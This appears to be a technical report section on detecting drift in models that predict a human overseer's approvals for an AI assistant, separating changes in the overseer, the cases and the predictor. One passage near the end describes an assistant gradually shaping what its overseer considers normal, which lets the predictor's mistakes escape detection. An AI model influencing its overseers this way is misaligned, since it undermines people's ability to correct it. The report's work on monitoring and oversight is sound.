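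The changes followed a pattern. People used the vague label "Liking" 25% less and the more specific "Labeling" 46% more, and the most common change was from "Liking" to "Labeling". They also worked faster and felt more certain. A language model given 30 examples with the later labels did slightly better on the remaining dialogues than one given the earlier labels. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret these results as growing competence. The results could also partly reflect a question-and-answer session the organizers held after the first round, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the practice.

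For an overseer model, learning of this kind matters as much as a change in values. A model trained on the first labels would be stale, because the people it imitates now draw the distinctions differently. Operators should also look at each category separately, because the total barely changed and would not have revealed the shift.

The next few days can help to separate these causes.

| Cause | Direction of flips | Usual answer on a later, rested day |
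|---|---|---|
| Indecision over close calls | balanced | either one |
| Fatigue | mostly towards approval, if approving is easier | the old one |
| Learning | often lopsided | the new one |
| Change of values | often lopsided | the new one |

The last two rows are the same because answers alone cannot distinguish them. Keswani and colleagues make a similar point about their kidney data, in which some participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. These participants may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that telling which requires asking people for their reasons.

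### Confirming an alarm on another day

Once an alarm has stopped the system from acting on predictions, the operators can wait a day before deciding whether the overseer has changed. The overseer in the earlier example disagrees with the model on 5% of cases in most sittings and 55% in one bad sitting out of ten. If a bad sitting sets off the alarm, 20 more questions in that sitting will almost certainly produce at least four disagreements and seem to confirm a change. If the operators ask the 20 questions on another day instead, the chance of at least four disagreements is only about 11%, assuming moods on different days are unrelated. If the overseer's disagreement rate had risen to 25% in every sitting, that chance would be about 77%.

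These questions should be a new random sample, because the answers that set off the alarm overstate the disagreement rate. A stale model that passes the check by luck will usually set off another alarm after about 37 more audits, so the operators should keep auditing.

Asking the overseer again about the cases that caused the alarm can also help. If the original answers were flukes, most of the new ones will match the model's predictions. If the overseer gives the same answers again, the disagreement is lasting, but it may not be new, because the model may always have been wrong about those cases, as it was about some cases when its developers accepted it. If there is a stored answer to a similar question, the operators can check whether the overseer used to agree with the model.

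These checks work only if the overseer can't see the model's prediction before deciding. Suppose an overseer who sees it accepts it in three out of five cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. A stale model with a true disagreement rate of 25% would then show a rate of only 10%, the same as the baseline for a current model. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback affected people's choices about kidneys, so the risk extends to serious moral decisions.

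Hiding the prediction also means removing indirect cues, such as a preselected "approve" button or a policy of asking for confirmation only when the system predicts a yes. The overseer should not see their stored answer either, or learn that an alarm has gone off until they have finished the confirmation questions, because someone who is told that their views may have changed may start looking for ways in which they have. This does not require deception, since the operators can explain when the overseer starts using the system that some questions will be repeats or checks, without marking which ones.

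### Should a tired answer count?

There are reasons to take every answer at face value. The overseer has the authority to decide, and a system allowed to dismiss answers because the overseer seemed tired or careless could dismiss the corrections it most needs. An overseer who refuses a request at the end of a long day may have noticed something they missed that morning.

The objection is that people often would not stand by such answers. Someone who approves a dangerous command after 50 routine prompts has probably not decided that the command is acceptable. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral views but ignore the effects of fatigue and inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to answers that don't reflect a real preference, but they accept that someone who chooses one option 75% of the time may have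 a weak preference worth learning from.

When deciding what to do now, a system should obey a tired overseer's refusal, because waiting usually does little harm. If a tired overseer approves something dangerous, the system should ask again later before acting. When testing for a change of view, though, it should treat approvals and refusals given while tired the same way. Discarding only the approvals would leave an excess of refusals and make an unchanged overseer look stricter.

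The overseer should agree in advance, while rested, to a rule such as excluding from the test all answers given after the thirtieth question of a session. The system can still record those answers. If they differ consistently from the early ones, the sessions are too long, and retraining the model to match them would teach it to approve what the overseer is too tired to read.

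## Was it the overseer, the cases or the predictor that changed?

An alarm doesn't show what caused it, and a wrong guess can lead operators to the wrong fix. If a supplier has replaced the language model behind the predictor and the operators conclude that the overseer has changed, they will discard the overseer's earlier answers, which are still valid, and ask for hundreds of new ones. If the overseer has grown stricter and the operators restore last month's predictor, the system will keep approving requests that the overseer now rejects.

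Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe how a change of reviewers hid an improvement in an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026, and the average score barely changed. But a stricter reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. On those batches, the new reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below the original reviewer's. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation.

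The adjustment works because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. If both had become stricter together, the result would have looked the same as if the agent had become worse. With a single overseer, an assistant's operators always face this ambiguity because there is no second person to compare with. They have to hold something else fixed to find out whether the overseer has changed.

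### Product or judge?

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this question for companies that use one AI model to judge another. If the judge model's scores for an AI product's answers fall, either the product has become worse or the judge's supplier has changed the judge.

Li's main monitor uses two judges. A cheap one scores every answer, and a strong one, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random sample. The monitor uses the cheap scores as a proxy for the strong ones and corrects them with the sample. Each combination of a topic and a quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, has its own e-process, which measures the evidence that the average strong-judge score has fallen more than 0.05 below its old level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

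The second monitor uses a fixed set of anchor items that people rated before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one chosen at random. Another group of e-processes tests whether the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings has changed in either direction. A worse product cannot affect these items, so apart from false alarms, only a change in the judge can set off this monitor.

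A waiting window of W items connects the two:

- The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within W items after it, or if only the anchor alarm goes off.
- The verdict is "system", meaning the product, if the main alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within W items.
- The verdict is "none" if neither goes off.

The window is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main alarm may go off first. If both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because the product's scores mean little until someone recalibrates the judge.

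### How well the verdicts held up

Li tested the design on two datasets, each with 1,498 items and existing human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. Li ran each condition 60 times. In the main set-up, the strong judge scored 30% of the items and also rescored one of 200 anchors every five items. This cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

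Li also tested a real change by switching the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another, which raised the average score on most qualities slightly, by at most 0.07. The monitor correctly reported a changed judge in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and missed the change in the other ten. Detection on HelpSteer2 took a median of about 500 items, or about 100 anchor scorings. The monitor never attributed the change to the product, partly because the main monitor looks only for falls in quality and the new judge was more lenient.

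A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores and could set off the main alarm. Li ran this test 120 times on each dataset, and in half of those runs the product itself also got worse. The correct verdict in every run was "judge".

| Waiting window W | Wrongly blamed the product, HelpSteer2 | Wrongly blamed the product, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
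| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

A longer window delays a "system" verdict but did not cause more false ones against the judge.

With too few anchors, the verdict was usually wrong. Li simulated a judge whose scores dropped by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, rescoring one every 20 items. With a window of 50 items, 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR attributed the drop to the product, which had not changed. The main monitor collected evidence from the corrupted scores about 300 items faster than the anchors could reveal the problem. With 200 anchors, rescored one every five items, wrong verdicts fell to none on HelpSteer2 and five on TL;DR.

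Li also tested the same anchor scores with a common industry check, which repeats an ordinary z-test at the 5% level after every observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the e-processes.

Testing each topic separately also helped when the simulated decline was mild and affected only the helpfulness of creative writing. A test that pooled all topics missed this decline in every run. Separate tests detected it in half the runs when the strong judge scored 20% of items, and in nearly three-quarters when it scored 30%.

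Li's design assumes that the human ratings remain a valid standard, which is the assumption in doubt for an overseer model. The design collects no new human answers after the start, so if people's standards changed and the judge stayed the same, the monitor would detect no change and its verdict would be "none". If someone updated the judge to match the new standards, the anchor alarm would wrongly signal a fault. Li recommends having people rate the anchors again from time to time, but the tests cannot show when this is due.

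### Turning the design around

The disagreement rate depends on which cases arrive, what the predictor answers and what the overseer answers. Li keeps the human answers fixed and lets the judge vary. To diagnose a stale overseer model, the operators can vary one of these three at a time and keep the other two as they were at acceptance. They need stored old cases with the predictions and, for at least some cases, the overseer's answers.

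| Check | What it compares | Fresh answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the predictor change? | the current predictor's output on old cases with the stored answers | none |
| Did the overseer change? | stored predictions on old cases with fresh answers | about 60 |
| Did the cases change? | the old disagreement rate with the same rate reweighted to the present mix | none |

### Rerunning the predictor on stored cases

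Suppose the predictor disagreed with 100 of 1,000 stored answers at acceptance and now disagrees with 250 of the same 1,000. The predictor must have changed, because the cases and the overseer's answers to them are the same. Operators should measure disagreement with the stored answers, not just count changed predictions, since some changes are corrections. They should also leave out any stored answers used in retraining, because including them would make the new predictor look better than it is.

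The operators should run this check even if the version number hasn't changed, because, as Zhang and Esposito point out, a supplier can alter what it serves under the same model name. They should put each old request through the whole current system, along with the overseer's record of decisions as it stood at the time of that request. If they only resend the old prompt to the language model, they will miss changes in how the system builds its prompts, such as including less of the record.

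*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a sequential test for this purpose that compares an old model with a new one.

1. Give both models the same prompt.
2. Score each output between 0 and 1 for the behavior of interest. Call the old model's score b and the new one's b′.
3. Update a gambler's wealth: new W = old W × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε
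4. Report a change when the wealth reaches 20, for a 5% false-alarm limit. Otherwise, retrain φ on the scores so far and continue.

Here φ is a small neural network that learns which scores have become more or less common, and ε is the amount of change the operators are willing to ignore. If ε is zero and the models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the game is fair.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small language models and tested whether the outputs had become more toxic. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test caught even the least altered versions of one model, Llama 3, almost 80% of the time. False alarms stayed below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity. One resulting model was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less, so a routine update can change behavior unintentionally.

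For an overseer model, the score could be 1 if the prediction matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Scoring only whether the model approves would be a mistake, because the test compares only the overall distribution of scores. It could miss a predictor that became laxer about payments and stricter about calendars but still approved the same share of requests. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

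### Putting old cases to the overseer again

The matching check for the overseer keeps the predictions fixed. The operators draw old cases at random, ask the overseer about them today, and compare the answers with the predictions stored at acceptance. If the overseer has not changed, about 10% of the answers should differ from the predictions, even if the current predictor or the incoming cases have changed.

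The overseer does not need to have answered these cases before. Unused cases from the acceptance period are useful because the overseer has no earlier answer to remember. Anchor questions have a stored answer, so they can also show whether the overseer's answers have changed more often in one direction than the other.

Li's problem with too few anchors is worse here, because old cases compete with ordinary audits for one person's time. Suppose one answer in five goes to an old case and the overseer's views change. A betting test on current cases needs about 32 audits to detect the change, which takes 40 answers in all, while the same test on old cases takes about 160 answers. At 20 answers a week, the operators would wait six weeks after the alarm to learn its cause.

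It is quicker to ask the overseer again about a block of old cases after the alarm goes off, spreading the questions over several days. With 60 cases and a threshold of 11 disagreements, the chance of wrongly concluding that the overseer has changed is about 3%, and the chance of missing a rise in the disagreement rate to 25% is about 9%.

A random block of old cases can miss a reversal on a single topic. If the disagreements that triggered the alarm cluster on one topic, the old cases should come from that topic. After a complete reversal, ten such cases would produce about nine disagreements instead of one.

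### Reweighting old audits to the new mix

The remaining check estimates what the disagreement rate would be if only the mix of cases had changed. In the earlier example, the share of financial requests rises from one in eight to one in two. The old rates for routine and financial requests then predict

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%

so the new mix explains the whole rise. If only one request in four is now financial, the old rates predict 15%, and ten of the 15 points need another explanation.

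This prediction can be very uncertain, because the cases that are now common used to be rare. An acceptance check of 200 audits would include only about 25 financial requests. With half of requests now financial, the predicted rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 35%.

Real cases differ in more ways than one label can capture. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones and give the most weight to cases that could have come from either period. They then split a rise in errors into three parts, each with its own remedy:

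- If hard but familiar cases have become more common, the developers can retrain on old data with more weight on those cases.
- If the answers to similar cases have changed, the developers need new answers, or must give the model information that it lacks.
- If the errors come from cases that were rare or absent before, the developers need answers to those cases in particular.

The size of each part depends partly on the order of calculation. Suppose financial requests rise from one in eight to one in four, while disagreement on them rises from 45% to 85% and disagreement on routine requests stays at 5%. The overall rate rises from 10% to 25%. Changing the mix first attributes five points to the mix and ten to the answers, while changing the answers first reverses those figures. The rates for each type of request are more informative than either split.

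Banks carry out a similar diagnosis when a credit score becomes worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes checking first for chance variation, then for a new mix of loan products, then for different borrowers within each product. Any remaining decline counts as deterioration of the model. Products with no counterpart in the earlier period are monitored separately. An overseer model needs a further step, because the remaining decline could come from a change in the overseer or in the predictor. The two checks on old cases can distinguish between these.

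*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does the reweighting continuously. One betting test monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, a second test, which also uses the correct answers, is adjusted for the new inputs. If only the input test raises an alarm, the shift is harmless. If only the second test does, the answers have changed. If both do, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the inputs have moved too far for the adjustment to work. On medical-spending data, the results averaged over 200 runs showed the right pattern in all three situations.

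But a person's cases and views often change together. An overseer who starts a business may get more financial requests and also become more careful with money. Both tests could then react, and Prinster and colleagues would attribute this to a change in the cases alone. Asking the overseer to judge old cases again would reveal the change of view.

### Reading the signals together

The table shows the disagreement rates to expect in the running example.

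| What changed | Audits of current cases | Current predictions against stored answers | Stored predictions against fresh answers | Old rates reweighted to the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The overseer | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| The mix of familiar cases | 25% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| The predictor | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar cases arrived | 25% | 10% | 10% | no reliable estimate |
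| The overseer, and the predictor has caught up | 10% | 25% | 25% | 10% |

The last row describes successful retraining. The current predictor disagrees with the old answers because the overseer now disagrees with them too. Operators should therefore replace the stored answers and predictions after each retraining, or the checks will keep reporting a problem that no longer exists.

After an alarm, it makes sense to rerun the predictor and reweight the old audits first, because neither takes any of the overseer's time. Even if one check finds a cause, the others are still worth running, because more than one thing may have changed. A supplier's update may explain five points of a rise while a change in the overseer explains the other ten. If each of the three checks has a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result could be as high as 15%. If no check finds anything,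 the alarm may have been false, or the change may be on a topic that the old cases barely cover.

### Causes that remain entangled

For a new kind of request, the operators cannot recover what the overseer would have said before. If an assistant starts booking medical appointments in June and the overseer rejects many of its choices, the overseer may have become more cautious since March or may always have felt this way about medical matters. The overseer's old answers to other questions give only indirect evidence. The operators need new answers in either case.

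Missing information can also make it hard to tell a changed overseer from changed cases. After the delivery company's data breach in the earlier example, a request to share an address looks the same in the system's records, but the overseer now refuses it, even though their values may not have changed. Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors like this among the reasons answers to apparently identical cases change. Asking the overseer again will show that the answer has changed, but only their explanation will show whether the predictor needs to learn new preferences or a fact about the company.

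The AI system's own influence is the hardest cause to separate from the others. Hiding each prediction until the overseer has answered prevents direct copying, but months of use can still shape what the overseer considers normal. Someone whose assistant routinely shares their location may stop objecting to it. Asking old questions again would then correctly show that the overseer has changed, but not that the assistant caused the change. If the developers retrain on the new answers, the results will match the last row of the table, just as they would if the overseer had changed their mind independently.

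The predictor can also influence the overseer without triggering an alarm. If the overseer gradually comes to accept the predictor's mistakes, disagreement falls, and a test for a rise in disagreement will not detect the change. A drop from 10% to 4% is therefore also worth investigating if nobody has improved the predictor and the cases are no easier.

An experiment could provide some evidence of whether the system has influenced the overseer. The operators would choose half of the topics at random and have the system always ask the overseer about them instead of acting on its own predictions. If the overseer's answers to old questions moved towards the system's habits only on the other topics, the system's influence would be a likely explanation. With one overseer and perhaps 20 topics, the evidence would be weak, and habits formed on one topic may spread to another. An organisation with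 many overseers could randomly assign overseers instead of topics.

### Reviewing people and predictor together

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which AI judges assess conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents. A drop in the quality of the assessments can trigger a review of both the judges and the human raters, without deciding in advance which of them is at fault.

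A judge and a human rater independently label each sampled conversation. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. The disagreement may lead to a correction for the rater, a change to the judge or a clearer guideline. When an alarm seems to mean that either the person or the model has changed, it is easy to overlook that the question itself may have been ambiguous.

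Luo and Gao measure accuracy by subtracting the rate of false detections from the rate of true ones, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The judges had been in use for more than a year when they scored −0.022 for detecting failures of the agent's model in their first audit. They scored 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55 in later audits. The human reviewers also improved over one four-and-a-half-month period, by 0.11 to 0.16 depending on the measure. Guidelines, judges and training all changed during that time, so we can't tell from the figures which change helped.

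Later, the reviewers' labels always matched the audit's reference labels. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. Operators of a model of an overseer should be equally suspicious if its predictions always match the overseer's answers, and should check that the overseer still answers before seeing the prediction.

Meta's procedure relies on expert auditors who can overrule a rater, but with an individual overseer, nobody else can declare their new answer a mistake. Once the overseer has finished the old questions, the operators can show them the answers that changed and ask whether they changed their mind, misread the question, found it unclear or learned something new.
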